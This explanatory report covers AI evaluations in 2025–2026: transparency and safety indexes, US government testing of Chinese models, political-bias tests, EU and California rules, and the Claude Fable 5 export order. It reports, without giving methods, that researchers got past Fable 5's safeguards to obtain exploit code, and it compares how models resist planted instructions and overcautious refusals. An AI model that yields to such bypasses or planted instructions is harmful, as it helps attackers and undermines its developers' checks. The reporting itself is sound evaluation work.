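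Wan and colleagues report that the 2025 index prompted some companies to publish new information about how they protect their models from theft. An earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the US government they would protect their models found that 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, though the two lists of companies differ.

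The index's effect on legislation is harder to establish. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* expressed the hope in 2023 that it would guide policymakers. Wan and colleagues later wrote that the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, had incorporated it. This is the publishers' own account, and a law can demand similar disclosures without naming the index or requiring a score. EU rules have also influenced the index. For 2025 the researchers matched their questions on training data to the EU's template for companies' public summaries of that data. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the EU's Code of Practice for foundation models.

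This overlap will make the index's effect hard to measure from now on. The AI Act requires companies to publish the summaries, and Wan and colleagues expect scores to rise as a result. If scores do rise, the law will be a more likely cause than the index.

### Letter grades for safety

Safety is a broader and more contested subject than transparency. Whether a company has published its training costs is a yes-or-no question, but how safe the company is requires judgement. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute therefore had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six domains.

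| Domain | Indicators | Examples | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing before release | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military use | B− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable limits at which the company must act | B− |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities | D+ |
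| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing how a model should behave, reporting incidents | B+ |

The Institute's staff gathered evidence on all 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey they sent to each company. The experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The Institute converted the letters to numbers as American universities do (for example, B is 3.0, B− is 2.7 and C+ is 2.3), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

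Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. In judging current harms, one expert could treat a company's military work as decisive, while another looked mainly at the benchmarks. The domains count equally, so an indicator tends to matter more in a domain that has fewer of them. If an expert gave the same weight to every indicator in a domain, each of the four on existential safety would determine a twenty-fourth of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing a sixtieth.

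The Institute takes part of its evidence from two smaller projects. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks that companies publish, and the Safety Index uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence to assess those frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what companies were doing to avoid catastrophic risks, and the Institute uses its list of the companies' safety research. The Institute's own panel does the grading, but if SaferAI and the Safety Index agree about a company's framework, a buyer does not have two fully independent opinions.

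### A drop of 0.03

Eight companies appeared in both this edition and the previous one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. Mistral, new in the summer edition, finished last with 0.33, an F.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Both times |
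| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | Summer only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | Winter only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Neither time |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 and its grade fell from C+ to C. The published grades appear to have been rounded down, so that a company needs at least 2.3 for a C+, and OpenAI's score had dropped from just above that threshold to just below it. The Institute's scorecard marked the change with a downward arrow, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each received a C. In the winter OpenAI had shared a grade with Anthropic, and the gaps between its score and those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had hardly changed since then.

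A difference of 0.03 is too small to mean anything. If one of five experts grading a domain lowers a company from B to B−, the company's domain score falls by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01, so three such changes are enough to produce OpenAI's drop. Two members had also left the panel and one had joined, and the Institute had added two indicators, on military use and safety incidents.

If the Institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, OpenAI would have had a C+ in both editions and Anthropic a B−. In the summer edition, only one company, Mistral, would have failed instead of three. Neither rule is wrong, but readers who see only the letters can't tell which results were close.

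The average score of the eight companies fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Most of the drop came from the bottom of the table, since xAI and DeepSeek together lost 1.07 points and the top three together lost only 0.11. Small score changes could easily reorder the lower half, because the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other in the winter. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place and Meta's rise from sixth to fourth therefore look larger than they are, though both companies' scores changed much more than OpenAI's.

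### xAI and the missing survey

The summer edition was the first for which xAI did not return the survey. Meta returned it, after not doing so in the winter. xAI went down in the index and Meta went up, so the index may have reflected cooperation as well as safety.

The direct effect of answering the survey on a company's overall score must be small. Answering it is one of the ten indicators in information sharing. If the experts weighted those equally, the difference between the best and worst possible grade on it would change the overall score by about 0.07, much less than the 0.52 that xAI lost or the 0.22 that Meta gained.

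The indirect effect could be larger, because the survey also supplies evidence for other indicators. Sixteen of its questions concern whistleblowing policies, which companies often don't publish. xAI's grade fell from D to F for governance, the domain that includes whistleblowing, and from C to D for information sharing. These grades may have fallen because, without the survey, the experts knew less about the company than before.

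Other companies' scores provide a rough check on the survey's effect. DeepSeek didn't return the survey in either edition and fell slightly further than xAI. Z.ai, a Chinese company that returned it both times, also fell. Something other than the survey was clearly lowering scores in this part of the table. The experts also criticised xAI for problems that have little to do with the survey. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting worrying test results to release decisions. The missing survey probably lowered xAI's score, but the published grades don't show by how much.

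### What the press did with the grades

Letter grades, like gold medals, suit journalists because they are familiar and already express a judgment. Readers know from school what a C+ and an F mean, but an average of 41 out of 100 for transparency needs at least a sentence of explanation.

The Future of Life Institute lists the New York Times, the Financial Times, Reuters and Nature among the outlets that covered the winter 2025 edition, and TIME and CNBC among those that covered the first one. The list doesn't show whether the articles relied on the grades, but two articles from July 2026 did use the results to judge companies. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an article from the news agency AFP, led with the failings of the whole industry and mentioned in its summary that Anthropic had scored highest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from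 safety pledges even as capabilities grow* gave the grades of the top three companies and named those that had failed. The results came from the institute rather than the companies, and Axios quoted from the institute's press release.

Press coverage can repeat a company's rank without its grade. In the newsletter article *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Krishan (2026) described Anthropic, which had come first, as "the safest AI company in the world", and contrasted this with reports that the American military might have used Anthropic's technology in an attack on an Iranian school. But the experts had given Anthropic only a C+ and had criticised its military work. Their grade describes the company's safety practices and doesn't establish that its products are less likely to cause harm than anyone else's.

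Readers who saw only the grades would also have missed the experts' finding that Axios put in its headline, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Companies set out such promises in their safety frameworks, yet of the four, only Google DeepMind's grade for safety frameworks fell, from C+ to C. OpenAI's stayed at C+, Anthropic's rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−. The likely explanation is that the companies had also published fuller frameworks and the experts gave them credit for the added detail.

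### Did companies change their policies?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies now took part, after almost none had shown interest at first. Participation suggests that a company cares about its grade, but the number taking part had stopped growing by 2026, when five of nine companies returned the survey, compared with five of eight in the winter.

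The clearest change to follow an edition of the index is that Meta returned the survey. The Institute had recommended this in December 2025, and a company has no reason to complete the survey except the index. The change is very small, though, and can improve safety only if the answers are useful.

Anthropic went a little further in the winter edition, giving the Institute more details of its whistleblowing policy and promising to publish a version soon. The survey covers this, so it probably influenced the promise. Publishing an existing policy makes it easier to hold the company to that policy, but doesn't change what the policy allows.

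Companies may have published and improved their safety frameworks for reasons other than the Future of Life Institute's Safety Index. The winter edition recorded that xAI and Meta had formally published theirs, and the summer edition noted improvements at five companies. The institute itself connected the later updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, before the first Safety Index appeared, companies had also voluntarily committed to publish frameworks.

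The EU's Code of Practice is more likely than the index to have caused one of the improvements. In its summer edition, the Institute praised Google DeepMind for adding the risk of manipulation to its framework. Wan and colleagues had already noted this addition in 2025 and pointed out that it matches the Code, which Google had signed and which lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks.

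The Institute addresses its recommendations to each company by name, which gives another way to check whether companies respond. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to define measurable limits for their safety frameworks in December 2025, and asked all three again in July 2026. It also repeated its requests that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. Some of these changes may still come, since seven months isn't long for a large company to rewrite its rules. But the top three companies did revise their promises to pause in that time, in the opposite direction from the one the experts wanted.

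So far, the Transparency Index has a better record of changing what companies do than safety grades have, perhaps because its criteria are easier to meet. A company can disclose its energy use by looking up a number and getting a lawyer's approval. Adopting a binding limit on dangerous abilities could one day force it to hold back a profitable model, and moving from a C to a C+ gives it little reason to take that risk.

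### Objections to the Safety Index

Axios pointed out that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its experts share its concerns. The Institute describes the panel as independent, says it chose the members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and leaves all the grading to them.

This protects companies from an Institute employee who wants to mark them down, but the Institute still chooses the experts and the indicators. Even if a fifth of the indicators were uncontroversial, the overall grade would still depend on whether existential risk deserves a sixth of the score. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That indicator measures agreement with a political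 demand more than a safety practice. If the indicators were weighted equally, it would make little difference to the total, but critics can easily cite it.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls that suit them, and that outsiders can examine an open model. The objection has some merit for one indicator, whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through further training. A company can hardly do that once anyone can download the model.

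Releasing models openly explains little of Mistral's score of 0.33, however, since Alibaba also does so and scored 0.87. The experts criticised Mistral for having no published safety framework and for playing down the risks of advanced AI, and a company can fix both without closing its models. Mistral's models are also not all open. The Transparency Index classed its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, as closed.

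A more serious problem is that the experts mostly see what companies choose to publish, so a company with good security and a secretive legal department may look the same as one with no security. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't verify most company claims and has to assume that official reports are true, which it calls a significant limitation given what is at stake. It leaves out some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies disclose too little to compare. It uses the survey to try to fill such gaps. It also gives the experts a summary of Chinese law, so that they don't mistake a company's reliance on government rules for a lack of rules.

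The survey helps only if companies answer truthfully, but those that answer get credit for cooperating and a chance to present unpublished practices in a good light. The gap between the reports companies wrote themselves and those the researchers wrote suggests that the Transparency Index has the same problem. Without some reward, though, fewer companies would answer, and the experts would know even less.

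It is also hard for outsiders to check how the experts use their freedom to choose their own weights. The Transparency Index researchers publish their reasons for every point and how often two scorers agreed. The Institute publishes the evidence and average grades but keeps each expert's grades confidential. If six experts gave a company a C and the seventh gave it an F, readers would see only a lower average. The Institute acknowledges that using expert judgement can conflict with grading consistently, but says the experts work from a common scale of absolute standards. Confidentiality may make it easier for an academic to fail a company that funds research in the field. Publishing the spread of grades in each domain, without names, would preserve that protection and show readers when a change such as OpenAI's 0.03 was smaller than the disagreement among the experts.

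## Governments as testers and buyers

A government can act on a bad evaluation of an AI company's product by refusing to buy it or restricting who may use it, whereas a nonprofit has to rely on others to act. Since 2025 the US government has written political neutrality into its rules for buying AI, tested Chinese models and published the scores, and briefly forced one American model off the market. It had a stake in each result, which makes its tests harder to interpret than a university's.

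### The DeepSeek evaluation

The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, which also tests face recognition programs. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under the new name in June 2025. A month later, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

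CAISI released its results on models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI ran 19 benchmarks on three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4). Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

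The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in cybersecurity and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The DeepSeek models' safeguards were also much weaker, both against users asking for harmful help and against outsiders planting malicious instructions in material the model was reading.

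Lutnick introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores give a more mixed picture. CAISI set out results for most of the same models in December 2025, when it evaluated another Chinese model:

| Benchmark (% solved) | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
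| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU | Academic knowledge, many languages | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
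| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The best American score is higher than V3.1's in every row, but by only 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks and gpt-oss on six. Companies could download DeepSeek's model and run it on their own computers, and gpt-oss was the only American model in the group that also allowed this. For buyers who wanted to run a model themselves, DeepSeek was ahead on most of these tests, though not on security.

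### Headlines and bans

The technology press used the results to judge the models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) listed the findings on cost, security and propaganda. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, also called DeepSeek "slower", although speed was not among NIST's announced key findings. The headline credited the warning to "researchers", while the article itself mentioned the evaluation's government backing.

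The first bans on DeepSeek came before the evaluation, so it can't have caused them. By February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had barred DeepSeek from state devices, and the US Navy had told its personnel not to use it. Officials mostly worried that users' data would end up in China, a risk that no benchmark measures. In December 2025, after the evaluation, Congress used its annual defence bill to keep DeepSeek's AI out of the Pentagon's systems. That ban depends on who made a model, so it would also cover a new DeepSeek model with excellent security scores.

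CAISI's work did reach Congress in 2026. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described how Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had come to use Chinese models. The two chairmen recommended barring such models from federal contract work. In their foreword they cited NIST's finding that a model from Zhipu, a Chinese lab also known as Z.ai, was the most capable at cyber tasks of any open-weight model so far. (An open-weight model is one that anyone can download.)

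In 2025 Lutnick treated DeepSeek's low scores as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A year later the chairmen treated a Chinese model's high score as a danger. Both arguments can be right, since poor security harms the model's user and skill at hacking harms everyone else. But if officials choose the same policy whether scores are low or high, the scores probably didn't decide the policy.

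### Is CAISI a neutral tester?

CAISI's later evaluations make it possible to check whether its national interest affected its results. NIST is open about that interest. Its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the centre's newest name, lists among the centre's tasks assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

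| Published | Chinese model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind older American models on cyber and software tasks |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Probably the best open-weight model at its release, roughly level with an OpenAI model from December 2025 |
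| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, well behind the leading American models |

The V4 evaluation shows how much a model's results depend on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI combined its benchmarks into one score by estimating the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. On its scale, as on Chatbot Arena's, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a lead that multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

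CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects. Simple averages of the benchmark scores in each subject show where the gap comes from:

| Subject | Benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1 | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | 1 | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Software engineering | 2 | 79.5% | 59% | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | 2 | 87.5% | 82% | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 98.3% | 96.3% | 2 |

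A tester who looked only at science and mathematics would have judged the two models nearly equal. CAISI was free to choose which subjects to test, just as DeepSeek was free to choose the benchmarks for its own report.

CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also argues that its set is harder to game because two of the nine benchmarks were not public. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark that OpenAI had already abandoned as contaminated, and by 34 points on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language. One would expect a larger gap on the private test if DeepSeek's training had covered the public one or tasks like it, but a harder test also tends to spread models further apart.

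Some of CAISI's findings went against its country's interest. V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the 2025 result on cost. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model resisted planted instructions better than other open-weight models did, and that no publicly known attack of this kind worked on it. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks to check that it was running the model properly.

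The strongest support comes from the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests and found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, as CAISI had. It estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models succeeded in six or seven. Britain is an American ally, so it isn't disinterested, but it has less reason than Lutnick's department to make American companies look good.

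CAISI's ability scores therefore look sound, but its safeguard comparisons need more careful reading. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested American models as their makers sell them, with extra filters, but ran the Chinese model from downloaded files, without any filters Z.ai might add to its own service. This is the right comparison for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2, but CAISI acknowledges that it may be unfair to Z.ai's hosted product. The choice of what to measure also remains political. CAISI counted how often models repeated Chinese government narratives but had no matching test for American government ones.

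### The order against "woke AI"

The US government also wanted its own purchases to meet a political standard. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write the guidance.

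The guidance came out on 11 December, three weeks late. The office's director, Vought, addressed it to the heads of all federal agencies (*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). According to Government Executive (2025), models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal procedures, and had to look for existing contracts that needed changing. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned vendors that they could lose contracts if they broke the new clauses (*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). By May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) had written the principles into its purchasing instructions.

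Under Vought's guidance, agencies judge compliance mainly from documents that vendors supply. They may ask which bias evaluations a vendor has run and what the results were, and a lab that has already published such a test can cite it. The guidance doesn't name a benchmark or set a passing score.

Agencies may get more help with testing. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government and runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out models. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would select and interpret benchmarks for the platform. The agreement is the most direct route so far from a government evaluation to a government purchase. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions evaluating performance, security and functionality, but not neutrality.

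### How OpenAI and Anthropic measured political bias

OpenAI published its test on 9 October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics and phrased each topic in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model then graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's anger
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
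- covering only one side
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. All the models stayed close to neutral on calmly worded prompts but showed more bias on emotional ones, and strongly liberal prompts led to more bias than strongly conservative ones. OpenAI didn't test any rival's model.

It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most questions people ask ChatGPT aren't about politics. If one answer in 100 concerns politics, 0.01% of all answers could be as much as 1% of the political ones.

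Anthropic's test, published on 13 November, compares a model's answers to pairs of opposing requests. One prompt might ask for an argument that the Democrats have the better health policy, and the other asks for the same argument about the Republicans. If the model writes a full essay for one party and only a few lines for the other, the pair counts against it. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers, and released the test so that other companies could run it.

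| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic's own models came third and fourth, so its table is better evidence of recognition than OpenAI's test, which covered only its own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, which is a weakness because a model may prefer answers written in its own style. When Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of the answers. Anthropic also acknowledged that it couldn't run every company's model under identical conditions. Those differences could change the order of the top four, whose scores are close, but are unlikely to explain Llama's score.

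Even-handedness is also only one of the order's two requirements. The other is "truth-seeking", which a model would fail if it argued equally well for a true claim and a false one, even though it would get full marks on Anthropic's test.

### Did the order prompt the tests?

OpenAI published its test 78 days after the order and Anthropic 113 days after it, both before the guidance was due. Anthropic had another reason to hurry. In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, publicly attacked the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a statement defending Claude against the charge of political bias. Anthropic didn't mention the order when it published the test three weeks later.

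But labs had started working on political bias before July. In February 2025, OpenAI's published rules for its models called for an objective point of view by default. In April, Meta announced that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about half as often as its predecessor. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May, included a check for political bias. The order probably had more influence on when and how prominently the labs published their tests than on whether they worked on bias. Gender Shades may have affected IBM similarly.

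Anthropic has continued to report the measure. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on political even-handedness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, published the same day as Vought's guidance, has no comparable score. A purchasing officer who wants to compare the two companies can use a table from 2025, but Anthropic made it.

Three outside researchers, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, had meanwhile shown more than 10,000 Americans 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. They published the results in May 2025. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and many Democrats saw the same lean as Republicans did. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people noticed less slant.

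OpenAI also scored below Google in Anthropic's table, so two very different methods ranked the two companies in the same order, although they were applied to different model versions. Meta had said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about as rarely as Grok, but Llama 4 scored 30 points below Grok in Anthropic's test. Meta counted opinionated answers, while Anthropic compared the effort that went into answering opposite requests, so a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

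The way a test asks its questions also affects the results. Paul Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that models gave different answers to a popular political quiz when they could reply freely instead of having to pick an option. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers can approximate neutrality but never fully achieve it, because somebody has to decide which views count as the two sides. Enforcing "ideological neutrality" therefore requires a definition, which the rules so far leave to the agency and the vendor.

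### What the law requires in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, are the main laws that require developers of the largest models to evaluate them or report on evaluations. Both use numerical thresholds to determine which companies must comply, but neither sets a minimum score for a model.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
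| Who has the strictest duties | Makers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 calculations in training | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Duty to evaluate | Test with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and a summary of the assessments with each new model |
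| Outside evaluators | The code of practice generally expects them | The developer must disclose how far it used them |
| Benchmark named | None | None |
| Score required | None | None |

EU law allows the European Commission to consider a model's benchmark results when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, so a high score could bring a company more duties. The law does not specify which benchmarks the Commission should use.

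The EU's code of practice, from July 2025, adds detail for companies that sign it. They must test for four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must also set their own measurable levels for each risk and explain what they will do when a model reaches one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it obeys the Act.

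California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a lab promises to hold back any model that scores above 50% on a certain test of weapons knowledge, and then releases one that scores 60%, it may have broken the law. A lab that promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards" runs much less risk. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to keep measurable limits out of these documents, even though the experts behind the AI Safety Index had been asking for them.

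Lawmakers have good reason not to name a benchmark in a statute. SWE-bench Verified went from a new standard to an abandoned one in 18 months, and amending a statute takes longer than that. But without a named benchmark, regulators have no agreed result to cite when deciding whether a model is too dangerous, as the US government had to do with Claude Fable 5.

### The evidence against Claude Fable 5

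Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

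A test by Amazon's researchers, not by a government body, triggered the order. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials the night before the order to share the researchers' report, which described a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, which makes it an unlikely source of a malicious complaint, but it also sells competing models.

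*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the finding. The researchers had got the model to point out a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could write it, including an older and much smaller Claude model.

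This comparison matters more than the original finding, because removing one model protects nobody if every model on the market can do the same thing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed her the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

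Officials gave a different account. Sacks wrote in a post that a trusted partner had found the weakness and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*. The article also mentions a report, from unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the technique. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident".

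The order contained little evidence. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had described the weakness only verbally. According to the Harvard Law Review, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and it took the form of a notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. Bright Defense's *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls*, drawing on Reuters, adds that the letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. The government has not disclosed how much evidence it required. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts "murky".

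Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, was later questioned in Congress and said "It wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but such an evaluation can be a judgement that officials reach in a meeting. No public document shows that the bureau had tested the model or compared it with others. Officials may also have had older motives. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic had angered officials a week before the release by giving an earlier Mythos model to 150 more organisations, and that the order may already have been in preparation.

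The safeguards did better in more systematic tests. Before the release, the US government, the UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a method that worked broadly. After the order, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, CAISI thought well of safeguards that the export control bureau, which is also part of the Commerce Department, had treated as a national security problem.

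The evaluation result that played a part was a single demonstration from a company with its own interests. Weeks of broader testing before the release did not prevent the order, though CAISI's later tests may have helped to end it. According to DW, Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

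In response to the demonstration, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the report was the reason, and few fixes can be linked so clearly to a finding. But the new filter also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the filter made the product slightly worse for customers and added very little safety.

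Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for such weaknesses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each weakness on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, by Anthropic's tests. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release, but didn't say which test would show that a model had reached that level.

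## Public safety rankings of AI models

Researchers published 102 safety benchmarks between 2018 and March 2024, but only 12 had been used to evaluate the leading models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues cited this count in *HELM Safety* when they launched a shared set of safety tests at Stanford University in November 2024. Chatbot Arena and several other leaderboards already compared models' abilities, but no similar leaderboard ensured that the major models were all given the same safety tests.

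### A common test for 24 models

HELM Safety combines five existing benchmarks. One contains 58,492 questions about social bias, and the other four contain mostly requests that a model should refuse. One of those four, XSTest, also includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model can therefore lose points for being too cautious as well as too compliant.

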